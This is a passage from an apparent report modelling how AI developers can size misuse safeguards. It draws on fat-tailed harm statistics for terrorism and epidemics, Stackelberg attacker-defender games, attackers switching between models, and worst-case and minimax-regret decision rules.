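Processes that multiply can produce such a tail. Imagine a self-copying program that doubles the number of infected computers every hour, with a 65% chance after each doubling that somebody stops it. The chance that it continues past k doublings is 0.35^k, which shrinks quickly. But each doubling also doubles the damage, and the number of infected computers has a tail exponent of about 1.5. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, describes a similar pattern in pandemics, whose growth rates vary modestly while their death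 tolls vary enormously.

The mean of X raised to the power p is

E[X^p] = m^p × α/(α − p)

if p is less than α, and infinite otherwise. Take α = 1.5 and let every attack injure at least 10 people, so that the median attack injures 16.

| People injured | Share of attacks | Added to mean severity (p = 1) | Added to mean squared severity (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 96.8% | 20.5 | 649 |
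| 100 to 1,000 | 3.1% | 6.5 | 2,051 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.097% | 2.1 | 6,487 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.0031% | 0.6 | 20,514 |
| More than 100,000 | 0.0001% | 0.3 | infinite |

Attacks ten times as large are about 32 times rarer. If harm is proportional to severity, each row therefore adds about a third as much as the row above, and the rows sum to 30 people per attack. If harm grows with the square of severity, an attack ten times as large does 100 times the harm, so each row adds about three times as much as the row above and the total grows without limit.

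The developer then cannot rank its safeguards. A safeguard that stops 99 attacks in 100 at random leaves a hundredth of an infinite expected harm, which is still infinite. Halving the size of every attack also leaves it infinite. J(s) is therefore infinite for both safeguards, whatever they cost. Only a safeguard that caps the size of an attack would make J(s) finite.

### Why the record is misleading

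The average harm in any list of past attacks is finite, even if the true average is infinite. If the true exponent is 1.5 and p = 1, the average of a large sample falls below the true mean about two times in three, because the largest attacks contribute much of the mean and most samples contain too few of them.

Suppose the first 100 attacks injured 25 people on average, against a true mean of 30. If the next one injures 1,000 people, the average jumps to nearly 35. An attack that large happens once in 1,000 attacks, so a developer could easily underestimate the mean for decades, then overestimate it after one such attack. If p = 2, more data don't help, because the average of the squared severities typically doubles with every tenfold increase in the number of attacks recorded.

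### Terrorist attacks

The best-studied record of deliberate harm covers terrorism. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) fitted a power law to attacks above a minimum size in a database covering 1968 to 2006. They report the exponent of the density, which is α + 1, so their 2.38 for deaths corresponds to α = 1.38. The table converts their other results the same way.

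| Attacks | Attacks in the fitted tail | α | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, by deaths | 547 | 1.38 | 0.06 |
| All, by deaths and injuries | 478 | 1.48 | 0.07 |
| In industrialised countries | 158 | 1.02 | 0.09 |
| Elsewhere | 438 | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| With explosives | 412 | 1.52 | 0.07 |
| With firearms | 744 | 1.37 | 0.05 |
| With chemical or biological weapons | 19 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If α is 1.38, mean deaths per attack are finite, but expected harm is infinite when harm grows as deaths raised to a power of 1.38 or more. The estimate of α for industrialised countries, 1.02, is worse for a developer and implies a mean 51 times the smallest attack in the tail. An estimate one standard error higher gives a mean only 10 times the smallest attack, and one standard error lower gives an infinite mean.

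The chemical and biological figure is the most relevant to AI developers but has the weakest evidence. It is based on 19 attacks, and Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded casualty count for the largest, the Tokyo sarin attack, is too high.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, nearly six times as many as the next largest attack in the data. To test whether this was an outlier, Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, removed the event, fitted a tail to the remaining 13,273 deadly attacks, and estimated the chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007. They repeated the fit on thousands of random resamples of the data to allow for sampling error. A power-law tail gave a 30% to 35% chance, depending on whether they fixed the point where the tail begins, and a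 lognormal tail gave 11%.

The 2007 study had rejected the lognormal, but when Clauset and Woodard compared it with the power law on attacks that killed at least ten people, they could not tell which fit better. A second database gave α = 1.91 instead of 1.4, although the power law fit it poorly, perhaps because many of its death tolls are round numbers. With a harm function whose exponent is 1.5, expected harm is therefore finite for the second database and infinite for the first.

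Clauset and Woodard also treat all attacks as draws from one unchanging process, and they point out that the record reflects whatever governments did to prevent attacks at the time. Nearly all the recorded attacks are shootings and bombings by people without AI systems. The record is decent evidence that the harm of deliberate attacks has a heavy tail, but poor evidence about the exponent for attacks that AI might make possible.

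### Epidemics

Death tolls from epidemics vary even more. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about two-fifths of the deaths, and the four deadliest epidemics for about four-fifths. The first ten epidemics on the list killed an average of 7.4 million people, and including the eleventh, the Black Death, raises that average to 19 million.

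In "Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases," Cirillo and Taleb fitted a tail distribution to the 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths and estimated a tail exponent α of about 0.62. When α is below 1, the mean is infinite, so a developer facing harms with such a tail would get infinite expected harm even without a convex harm function. The result held when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20% and when they dropped up to seven epidemics. They acknowledge that the standard error is large enough to allow a finite mean, but they prefer not to rely on one.

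Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal distribution fits them well. A power law fits about as well only for the 21 largest. In a true Pareto tail, the exponent would be the same wherever the tail is assumed to start, but Corral's estimate rises with the starting point, which is typical of a lognormal. Data simulated from his lognormal also looked just like the real data on the tests Cirillo and Taleb had used.

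Corral is right that the data don't establish a power law, but his lognormal has a spread of σ = 3.58. If nothing limits the death toll, it implies an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the recorded average. If harm grows with the square of deaths (p = 2), average harm equals that of an epidemic that kills 14 billion people, more than are alive. A developer therefore needs a limit on harm whether the distribution is lognormal or a power law.

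Cirillo and Taleb assume that no epidemic can kill more than the 7.7 billion people alive in 2020. With this limit, the mean for epidemics above the 200,000-death threshold is 20.1 million deaths instead of infinite. The recorded average for those epidemics is 13.9 million. They call the 20.1 million figure a shadow mean because it isn't directly visible in the data.

### Weitzman's argument and the replies

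The economist Martin Weitzman argued that this problem arises even without assuming a power law. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asks how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. That unit is worth more the poorer people turn out to be then.

Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If people know the spread of the curve, disasters are rare enough for the average value of the extra unit to be finite. But they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the spreads that fit those observations gives a curve that looks almost the same in the middle, but its tail shrinks only as a power of the distance from the middle. The value of the extra unit grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls, which is faster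 than the tail shrinks, so the average is infinite. More observations thin the tail but never remove it. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

Uncertainty about the spread has a similar effect on a developer's estimate of harm. With lognormal severity and p = 2, mean harm is 7.4 times the harm of a median attack if σ = 1 and 66 million times if σ = 3. If the developer is almost certain that σ is 1 but allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is 3, the average factor is about 66,000.

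Weitzman did not leave his own answer infinite. He assumed that consumption can't fall below a level that amounts to death, and tied that level to λ, the value of survival as a multiple of current consumption. Under his assumptions, if a catastrophe that ends civilisation has probability q, people should be willing to give up a share

qλ / (1 + qλ)

of their consumption to avoid it. He gives the example of q = 0.5% and λ = 1,000, which makes the share 83%. With λ = 100, about what studies of individual lives suggest, it is 33%, and with λ = 10,000 it is 98%. Nobody knows what λ should be for a whole civilisation.

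Critics of the dismal theorem attacked its conditions, which concern people's preferences as well as the shape of the uncertainty. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of distribution matters, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many uncertain situations. Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects to the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as people approach ruin. If that value is bounded, the average is finite even if the tail is heavy.

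Pindyck adds that a thin-tailed threat can then justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. In the example with α = 1.5 and p = 2, if no attack can injure more than 1,000 people, the heavy-tailed threat has a mean squared severity of 3,700. An attack certain to injure 80 people is worse, because its squared severity is 6,400. If the limit is 10,000 people, the heavy-tailed threat's mean is 12,300, so it is worse.

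Weitzman had anticipated the point about bounds. He agreed that the infinity is easy to remove, but said that the finite number that replaces it depends on limits "that we really do not understand". The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how well anyone knows the limit.

People know fairly well how much harm many kinds of AI misuse could do. Weitzman says that heavy tails matter much less when a threat can affect only a small part of what a society has. Ransomware against a single company is limited in this way, unlike a pathogen that spreads between people. Weitzman's list of disasters that might compare with climate change includes pandemics, biotechnology and runaway computer systems, although he thought climate change was more worrying and admitted that this was little more than intuition.

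### How the assumed limit decides the safeguard

The stopping model illustrates how much the results depend on the limit. As before, each day of safeguard strength costs $0.1 million a year, the median attacker has 10 days, and harm grows with the square of an attacker's days (p = 2). The next table compares the earlier lognormal distribution of attackers' resources with a Pareto distribution that has the same median and α = 1.5.

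| Most harm one attack can do | Best strength, lognormal (days) | Best strength, Pareto (days) | Lowest expected cost, Pareto ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 135 | 141 | 24 |
| $10 billion | 244 | 355 | 59 |
| $100 billion | 409 | 891 | 149 |
| $1 trillion | 491 | 2,239 | 373 |
| No limit | 491 | none | infinite |

With the lognormal distribution, the limit stops mattering once it is high enough, because almost nobody has the resources to reach it. With the Pareto distribution, every tenfold rise in the limit makes the best safeguard two and a half times stronger. The two distributions give nearly the same answer at $1 billion, so a developer that is sure the limit is low doesn't need to choose between them.

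At the $8 million per life that US environmental regulators have used, $10 billion of harm is equivalent to 1,250 deaths and $1 trillion to 125,000. Suppose attackers' resources follow the Pareto distribution and the developer assumes harm is limited to $10 billion when the true limit is $1 trillion. It builds a 355-day safeguard with an expected cost of $1.14 billion a year, compared with $373 million for the best safeguard. If it assumes $1 trillion when the true limit is $10 billion, it builds a 2,239-day safeguard with an expected cost of $225 million a year, compared with $59 million for the best one. If it considers the two limits equally likely, it should build a safeguard of about 1,700 days, much closer to the best strength for the higher limit.

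A developer can also try to lower the limit on harm. If better screening of DNA orders or faster detection of outbreaks reduced the worst possible attack from $1 trillion to $100 billion, the lowest expected cost would fall by roughly $225 million a year. Within the model, any measure that achieves this for less than that amount is worth buying, even if it never stops an attack.

### Averaging only the worst cases

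Banks and insurers describe extreme losses with measures such as value at risk, which at the 95% level is the loss that only the worst 5% of cases exceed. Conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall, is the average loss within that worst 5%. A developer could limit its model's conditional value at risk, or add a multiple of that value to J(s).

Doing so can change which safeguard looks best. In the earlier comparison with σ = 1, refusal training that stops half of all attacks at random had a better average result than access rules that stop the most severe tenth, when harm was proportional to severity. But the worst 5% of attempts do, on average, 6.4 times the harm of a median attack under refusal training and only 3.2 times under the access rules. A developer that cares most about the worst cases can therefore prefer the access rules without guessing an exponent for its harm function.

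Conditional value at risk still depends on what the developer assumes about attacks it has never seen. Suppose the record shows that 95% of attacks injure fewer than 74 people, and the developer needs the average number injured in the other 5%. A lognormal tail with σ = 1 gives 122 people, and a Pareto tail with α = 1.5 gives 221. A Pareto tail with α = 1.02, the value measured for industrialised countries, gives about 3,760. If α is 1 or below, the average is infinite. Most of a reported figure can therefore come from the choice of tail rather than from the data.

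The average also depends on the assumed maximum death toll. Cirillo and Taleb's 20.1 million is an expected shortfall, the average number of deaths among epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people. With their other estimates unchanged, their formula would give about 8 million if an epidemic could kill at most a tenth of the world's population instead of all of it.

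## When attackers respond to the safeguard

Attackers who meet a stronger safeguard may try harder, give up or use a different model, and the best safeguard depends on how they react. The calculations so far do not include these reactions. In them, each attacker has a given number of days and makes the same attempt however strong the safeguard is.

### Spending against a fixed threat

The standard economic model of security spending leaves this reaction out. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that wants to protect a set of data, such as a customer list. Somebody tries to steal it with probability t, and a theft costs the firm λ. If the firm spends z on security, an attempt succeeds with probability S(z), which falls as z rises, but by less with each further dollar. The firm chooses z to minimise

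z + S(z) × tλ.

Suppose a defender would lose $100 million on average if it spent nothing on safeguards, and that spending z million dollars divides this loss by 1 + z/25. It does best by spending $25 million, which halves the loss and brings the total cost to $75 million.

Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two broad families of S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect without that spending. For the function in the example, the limit is 25%. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both economists taught, turned this into advice that spending more than 37% is usually uneconomical, which is a little too general. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, report that other researchers have extended the proof to a wider class of functions, but that the limit fails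 if the first dollars of protection achieve less than later ones.

Gordon and Loeb hold the threat probability t fixed because firms usually have more influence over their own weaknesses than over who threatens them. They also exclude catastrophic losses. Neither simplification suits a developer worried about biological weapons.

### A game in which the developer moves first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action, and a follower observes it and responds. A developer naturally fits the leader's role because it releases a model with its safeguards already in place, and attackers can test them. Solving the game means first finding the attacker's best reply to every possible safeguard, then choosing the safeguard that leaves the developer with the smallest loss after that reply.

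Let d be what the developer spends on its safeguard and a what the attacker spends (earlier, a was the number of attacks a year), both in millions of dollars. The attack succeeds with probability a/(a + d), so equal spending gives even odds. Success is worth v to the attacker and costs L in harm. The attacker's expected profit is

v × a/(a + d) − a.

One more dollar of effort raises his expected winnings by vd/(a + d)². He keeps spending until this falls to 1, which gives

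a = √(vd) − d,

or nothing once d reaches v. His chance of success is then 1 − √(d/v). An attacker with a prize of 16 responds as follows.

| Developer spends | Attacker spends | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 9 | 3 | 25% |
| 16 | 0 | 0% |

When the developer raises its spending from 1 to 4, the attacker raises his from 3 to 4. A developer that expected him to keep spending 3 would predict that he has a 43% chance of success, when the true chance is 50%. The error reverses when the developer goes from 4 to 9, where it would predict 31% and the true chance is 25%. Ignoring the attacker's response therefore overstates the benefit of a small improvement to a weak safeguard and understates the benefit of improving a decent one.

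The attacker in this game never spends more than a quarter of what the prize is worth to him. His budget matters only if it is smaller than that, so a developer may learn more by estimating how much attackers value the prize than by estimating their budgets.

The developer's expected cost is

d + L × (1 − √(d/v)).

While the attacker is still active, another dollar of protection reduces expected harm by L/(2√(vd)), so the best d is L²/(4v). This is below v only if L is less than 2v. If L is at least 2v, the developer should spend exactly v, which keeps the attacker away. With v = 10 and L = 20, it spends 10, half of L. If the attacker's spending a were fixed, the best d would never exceed a quarter of L, since a/(a + d) would then be the same kind of function as in the Gordon and Loeb example. The limit is higher when the attacker responds because the last few dollars drive the attacker away.

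Moving first helps the developer. If both sides had to choose without seeing the other's choice, the developer in this example would spend 4.4 and the attacker 2.2, and the attack would succeed one time in three. The developer's expected cost would be 11.1, compared with 10 when it moves first. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, prove that a defender never loses by moving first if the attacker has a single best reply, and conclude that defenders should generally advertise what they have spent.

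Advertising the safeguard's strength matters because an attacker who underestimates it will attack anyway. If he believes the developer has spent 4 when it has spent 10, he spends 2.3 and succeeds 19% of the time. The developer's expected cost rises to 13.8, although its safeguard is no weaker.

### Attackers who try harder before they give up

Zhuang and Bier studied how a government should divide money between defending against terrorism and against natural disasters. In their main example, an attack succeeds with probability a/(10 × (a + d + c)), where a is the attacker's effort, d is the added defence, and c is the security the target already has. If damaging the target is worth less than 10c to the attacker, he never attacks, so defences against him are wasted. If it is worth between 10c and 40c, he tries less hard as the defence grows. If it is worth more than 40c, he tries harder at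 first, then less hard until he gives up. For example, if c = 1 and damaging the target is worth 500 to him, his effort is about 6 against no defence, 12.5 against a defence of 11.5, and zero against a defence of 49.

Ebel and Mitra find the same rise and fall in a game where the attacker chooses how many times to try. In their example, each attempt costs him 1, a breach earns him 10 and costs the defender 10, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.75/(1 + z) after the defender has spent z. The attacker makes about 1.9 attempts if z = 0 and 3.7 if z = 2.15, and he stops at z = 6.88, which they call the price of deterrence. A defender who followed Gordon and Loeb and assumed a single attempt would spend about 1.7. The attacker would then get through 69% of the time, and the defender's expected cost, including the 1.7, would be 8.6, which is more than the 6.88 needed to deter him.

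A developer could easily misread this pattern. Suppose it strengthens a classifier slightly and then sees more attempts to get past it. The developer may conclude that the change backfired and undo it, even though attackers are succeeding less often and a further improvement would drive some of them away.

But safeguards may not deter some attackers. Zhuang and Bier say their result depends on an attack's chance of success falling to zero as spending on defence grows. If no affordable safeguard could push that chance below 5%, an attacker with a large enough prize would always find an attack worthwhile.

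### Several possible attackers

Suppose the developer is equally likely to face a weak attacker with a prize of 4 or a strong one with a prize of 16. A successful attack by either causes harm of 20.

| Developer spends | Weak attacker succeeds | Strong attacker succeeds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 13.5 |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0% | 21% | 12.1 |
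| 16 | 0% | 0% | 16.0 |

The developer does best by spending 4, which stops the weak attacker completely and leaves the strong one with a 50% chance of success. The average attacker has a prize of 10, and a developer that plans for that average spends 10, because L is exactly 2v. Spending 10 raises its expected cost from 9 to 12.1.

Spending 10 is also more than the developer should spend against either real attacker. It would spend 4 if it knew the weak one was coming, and 20²/(4 × 16) = 6.25 if it knew the strong one was. The best spending against a known attacker rises with the attacker's prize until the prize reaches half of L, then falls because driving the attacker away has become too expensive. The average attacker's prize happens to be half of L, where the best spending is highest.

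The plug-in choice can also be too low. If the strong attacker does harm of 80 instead of 20, the expected cost is 24 when the developer spends 4, 18.4 when it spends 10 and 16 when it spends 16. The best choice is then to spend 16, which deters both attackers. The best amount to spend rises from 4 to 16 as the strong attacker's harm rises from 32 to 64. Within that range, a developer that misjudges the harm by a factor of two can misjudge how much to spend by a factor of four.

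Hausken's *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain* (2014) studies a defender who moves first and knows only the probabilities of the attacker's resources and aims. The attacker puts everything he has into one of two targets, so he can't be deterred. In the main example, each target is worth 10 to the defender, and the attacker's resources are equally likely to take any value from zero up to some maximum. The defender does best to spend 1.08 on each target when the maximum is 2. The best amount peaks when the maximum is 2.34 and, by Hausken's formula, falls to about 0.55 when the maximum is 10. If a small advantage in resources almost decides the outcome, the defender gives up completely once the maximum passes 5.35. So a defender who learns that attackers have become richer can't tell from that alone whether to spend more or less.

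Hausken also finds that strengthening only one target can leave the defender worse off, because the attacker turns to the other. A developer that screens biology requests more strictly but leaves its cybersecurity screening unchanged should expect some attackers to switch to cyberattacks.

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader knows only the probabilities of different kinds of follower. Security researchers have mostly studied a version in which a defender has too few guards to cover every target and decides how often to protect each one. The attacker observes these frequencies and then picks a target. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using such games for AI oversight.

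Suppose one team of reviewers can watch either biology or cybersecurity traffic each day. Attacks on watched traffic fail, but an attack on unwatched traffic does harm of 30 in biology or 10 in cybersecurity. The attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. If the team always watches biology, the attacker chooses cybersecurity and does harm of 10. If the team watches biology on three days in four, chosen at random, either attack does harm of 7.5 on average, and no other schedule holds the attacker to a lower average.

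Now suppose that 80% of attackers are criminals who can profit only from cybersecurity attacks, while the other 20% want to do as much harm as possible. The team should watch cybersecurity every day, for an expected harm of 0.2 × 30 = 6. If it planned for the average attacker, who gains 6 from biology and 10 from cybersecurity, it would watch biology on three days in eight, and expected harm would rise to 6.75. The best schedule depends heavily on the size of the worst attack. If a biology attack caused a harm of 300 instead of 30, the team should watch biology on about 97% of days, even though only one attacker in five would attempt one.

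The random schedule works only if the attacker can't see which traffic the team is watching today. According to research Hausken mentions, a country that values its targets about equally should hide its defences and spread them at random. A developer can do this and still advertise its defences, as Zhuang and Bier advise, by announcing how much traffic its reviewers read but not which conversations.

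### Games about AI systems

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a race to find a weakness in an AI system. The defender pays for testing, which finds and closes the weakness at rate m, and for incident response, which repairs it at rate μ if the attacker finds it first. The attacker sees both rates and chooses his search effort. He earns v for each unit of time that the weakness stays open, so his prize is v/μ, and the race is the contest described above with m in place of d. He gives up when

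m × μ ≥ vr/c,

where r is how fast he finds weaknesses per unit of effort and c is what a unit costs him. A skilled attacker with a high r is therefore as hard to deter as one with a large prize.

In the paper's numerical example, vr/c is 4 and both rates start at 1, so the attacker succeeds half the time. The defender can deter the attacker by quadrupling the rate of testing or by doubling both rates. If a unit of either rate costs the same, doubling both is cheaper because it takes 2 additional units instead of 3.

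Deterrence may still cost more than it is worth. With harm of 8 per unit of time, it is the best choice only if a unit of testing costs at most 1 or a unit of repair at most 0.25. If testing costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the defender should buy a little of each and let the attacker succeed a third of the time. Cheaper repair would then lead the defender to buy more repair and less testing, so the attacker would succeed no less often, but each success would be shorter.

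Majumdar and Chavan assume harm is proportional to how long the weakness stays open. This assumption fits a hijacked assistant that leaks documents until somebody notices, but it fits badly when an attacker needs only a few answers, since he keeps them after the repair.

Whether continued testing can close every weakness depends on whether repairs last and whether new weaknesses keep appearing. Suppose there are 1,000 ways past a safeguard, and each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding any given one that is still open. If every repair works and lasts, about 990 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none remain. Repairs that cover whole families of attacks can greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. If each round finds only one of the 1,000 ways, at random, closing them one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If they fall into ten equal families and each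 repair closes a whole family, it takes about 29. But if the system keeps gaining abilities that bring new weaknesses, the developer can eventually close each weakness and still always have some open.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models attackers who use AI both to strengthen the attack and to weaken the defence. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time without AI on either side, and the defender's AI lowers this to 5.9%. If the attacker's AI then doubles the strength of the attack, the success rate rises to 11.1%. If it also halves the effect of the defender's AI, the rate rises to 16.7%, and most of the gain from the defence is lost. A stronger defence gives the attacker's AI more to weaken, which is another reason attackers may at first respond to stronger defences by investing more.

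Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, asks how security spending should change as AI becomes more capable. The model concerns firms that use AI in their own operations, and its attackers don't respond. A firm chooses how widely to deploy an AI system of capability θ, a breadth called α, and how much to spend on security, d. A breach has probability α/(α + d) and costs λαθ, where λ is the scale of the loss. Solving Choi's profit function gives a best deployment of

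α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

when λθ is more than 1, where μ measures how ready the firm is to use AI. With λ = 9 and μ = 10, the results are as follows.

| Capability | Best deployment if breaches cost nothing | Best deployment | Security spending per unit deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| 16 | 26 | 3 | 11 |
| 25 | 35 | 6 | 14 |

As AI improves, the firm deploys less of it until capability reaches λ, while security spending per unit rises throughout. This happens because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access to their data and tools, so breaches do more damage. Choi stresses that the effect weakens or disappears if the firm limits that access. A developer can similarly limit access by releasing a model widely but reserving its most dangerous abilities for vetted customers.

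### What nobody has checked against real attackers

These results come from theory and invented numbers. Majumdar and Chavan call their parameters "illustrative rather than calibrated". Their simulations agree closely with their formulas, but both make the same assumptions about attackers, so the agreement isn't evidence of how real attackers behave. Hausken leaves validation to future research, and Zhuang and Bier don't expect anyone to use their model for specific decisions, because its inputs are hard to estimate.

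The most useful prediction to test would be that attackers' effort rises and falls. To test it, a developer would need to know how much effort attackers made before and after it changed a safeguard, but it often cannot tell which users are attackers. Attackers who gave up or moved to another company's model leave no record.

The assumption that attackers weigh costs against gains is also more plausible for some attackers than for others. A ransomware gang probably makes a calculation like the one above. A lone novice with a grievance may not know or care how strong the safeguard is. Hausken cites work on defenders who face a mix of attackers, some who calculate and others who attack with a fixed probability. The stopping model is the better guide for the second kind.

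### Attackers who switch to another model

If one model refuses a request, the user can take it to another. Hugging Face's security team did this when commercial models blocked its investigation, and an attacker can do the same. The second model may be much easier to misuse, as FAR.AI's cost estimates showed.

Two models might be equally useful to the earlier attacker, whose prize is 16. If one developer spends 1 on its safeguard, the attacker will spend 3 against it and succeed 75% of the time, for an expected profit of 9. If the other developer spends even slightly more than 1, he will attack only the first model. The second developer will see attacks on its model stop for about a sixteenth of what it would cost to deter him from attacking at all, but he will still succeed 75% of the time against the first model.

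How much this matters depends on how good the alternative is. In the stopping model, suppose that every attacker the safeguard stops turns to an unprotected model and does a share k of the harm he would have done with the better one. The last day of strength then prevents only 1 − k of the harm it seems to prevent, and the condition for the best strength becomes

c = (1 − k) × L × f(s).

With the original numbers, $0.1 million a day and $100 million for each success, the results are as follows.

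| Harm still done after switching | Best strength (days) | Cost of safeguard ($m) | Harm prevented ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66 | 6.6 | 97 |
| 50% | 52 | 5.2 | 47 |
| 90% | 26 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| 95% | 17 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that counts only the attacks made with its own model would choose 66 days in every row. Bono makes a similar argument about organisations that defend themselves against hackers. Each organisation's spending on defence pushes attackers towards the others, so it benefits that organisation more than it benefits everyone as a whole, and organisations spend too much on protecting themselves. They also spend too little on sharing information about attacks, because most of the benefit goes to others. Bono gives economic reasoning for this but no formal derivation.

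Competition between AI developers to strengthen safeguards is less wasteful if all of them take part, because attackers then run out of easy alternatives. Suppose two equally capable models both have 10-day safeguards, and attackers use whichever is weaker. The total cost is $52 million a year. If only one developer moves to 66 days, it spends $5.6 million more and prevents no harm because attackers use the other model. If both move to 52 days, the best common strength, the total falls to $15.4 million. An equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would remove this benefit, because nobody can add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded.

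A safeguard can still help when attackers switch to something else. Bono points out that an attacker with a very large prize, such as a state, will rarely abandon a target, but strong defences may force it to use simpler and less effective methods. Similarly, a safeguard on the most capable model helps if it pushes attackers to a worse one. That benefit shrinks as the alternatives improve. If the alternatives go from doing half the harm of the leading model to doing nine-tenths of it, the leading developer's best safeguard falls from 52 days to 26, even though its own model and its attackers have not changed.

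## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The calculations so far need a probability for each kind of attacker, and a developer may have good reason to doubt the ones it has. The nine human experts in the ransomware study disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the record of terrorist attacks is not enough to determine how heavy the tail is. Decision theorists have developed several rules for such cases, some of which use no probabilities and others several sets of probabilities at once.

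Suppose a developer faces one attempt a year from an attacker with 10, 50 or 500 days. As in the stopping model, the attacker succeeds if he has more days than the safeguard's strength, and a success does $100 million of harm. Each day of strength costs $0.12 million a year. Only strengths of 0, 10, 50 and 500 days are worth comparing. A 30-day safeguard, for example, costs more than a 10-day one but stops only the same attacker.

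| Strength (days) | Total if attacker has 10 days ($m) | If 50 days | If 500 days | Worst total | Largest regret | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 101.2 | 101.2 | 95.2 | 41.2 |
| 50 | 6 | 6 | 106 | 106 | 46 | 16 |
| 500 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 58.8 | 60 |

Each total is the safeguard's cost plus any harm. A safeguard's regret is its total minus the lowest total any safeguard achieves against the same attacker. The expected costs assume probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three attackers.

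A developer that plans for the most likely attacker, who is also the weakest, builds 10 days of strength. The worst-case rule leads to 500 days, because that option has the smallest figure in the worst-case column, 60. Minimax regret and expected cost both lead to 50 days, which has an expected cost of $16 million.

### The worst-case rule

Under the worst-case rule, the developer finds the highest total each safeguard could lead to and chooses the safeguard whose highest total is lowest. The rule comes from *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950). Wald assumed that a decision maker knows only that the true probability distribution belongs to some given class. He showed that the problem can be treated as a two-person game in which one side's loss is the other's gain, and he set out solutions that minimise either the average risk or the maximum risk.

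The game describes an attacker who looks for the most damaging target fairly well, but it doesn't fit the developer's uncertainty here, because nobody chooses whether the next attacker has 10 days or 500 in order to hurt the developer. Even if the chance of a 500-day attacker were one in a million, a developer following the rule would spend an extra $54 million a year to prevent an expected harm of $100.

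Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that the expected-cost method turns into this extreme caution when the harm function becomes steep enough. Suppose the developer weights totals so that each extra $14 million makes the outcome count as twice as bad. With the probabilities in the table, the developer is then about indifferent between the 50-day and 500-day safeguards, and prefers 500 days under any steeper weighting. If the strongest attacker's probability were one in a million, the developer would switch to 500 days when the badness doubled with each extra $2.3 million.

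The worst-case rule gives no useful guidance when some attacker can beat every safeguard. If the developer compares only the harm, every safeguard has the same worst case, $100 million. If it also counts the cost of the safeguards, the best choice under the rule is no safeguard at all. The same happens when the strongest attacker can be stopped, but only for more than $100 million. At $0.12 million a day, stopping an attacker with 800 days costs $96 million, so a developer following the rule buys an 800-day safeguard. Stopping one with 900 days costs $108 million, so the developer buys nothing and is left open even to attackers with 10 days. This case is realistic, because the most capable states can probably get past any safeguard a company can afford.

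The developer could also withhold the model. If that costs $70 million and one attacker is unstoppable, then under the worst-case rule the developer should withhold it. The choice then depends only on whether withholding costs less than the harm that attacker would do, so learning more about weaker attackers would not change it.

Harm that the safeguard doesn't affect can also change which safeguard the worst-case rule picks, although it never changes which one has the lowest expected cost. Suppose that in years with 10-day attackers, ordinary criminals also do $200 million of harm without AI. The first column of totals becomes 300, 201.2, 206 and 260, and the worst-case rule now picks the 10-day safeguard. Anderson and Zachary describe the same problem in energy planning, where the cost of converting home heating to hydrogen could determine how many power stations to build.

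*A Robust Stackelberg Game for Cyber-Security Investment in Networked Control Systems* (Shukla, An and colleagues, 2021) simulates a defender who has a fixed budget for protecting a power network's generators, doesn't know the attacker's resources, and prepares for the strongest attacker. When the attacker was too weak to attack at all, this defender spent most or all of its budget, while one who knew the attacker's resources would have spent nothing. Against a slightly stronger attacker, it did 23% worse than the informed defender because it fully protected the two most important generators when it should have spread its money over five. The loss was small, less than 1%, only against strong attackers.

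### Minimax regret

If C_i(s) is the total for strength s when attacker i turns up, the regret is

R_i(s) = C_i(s) − the lowest C_i of any available safeguard.

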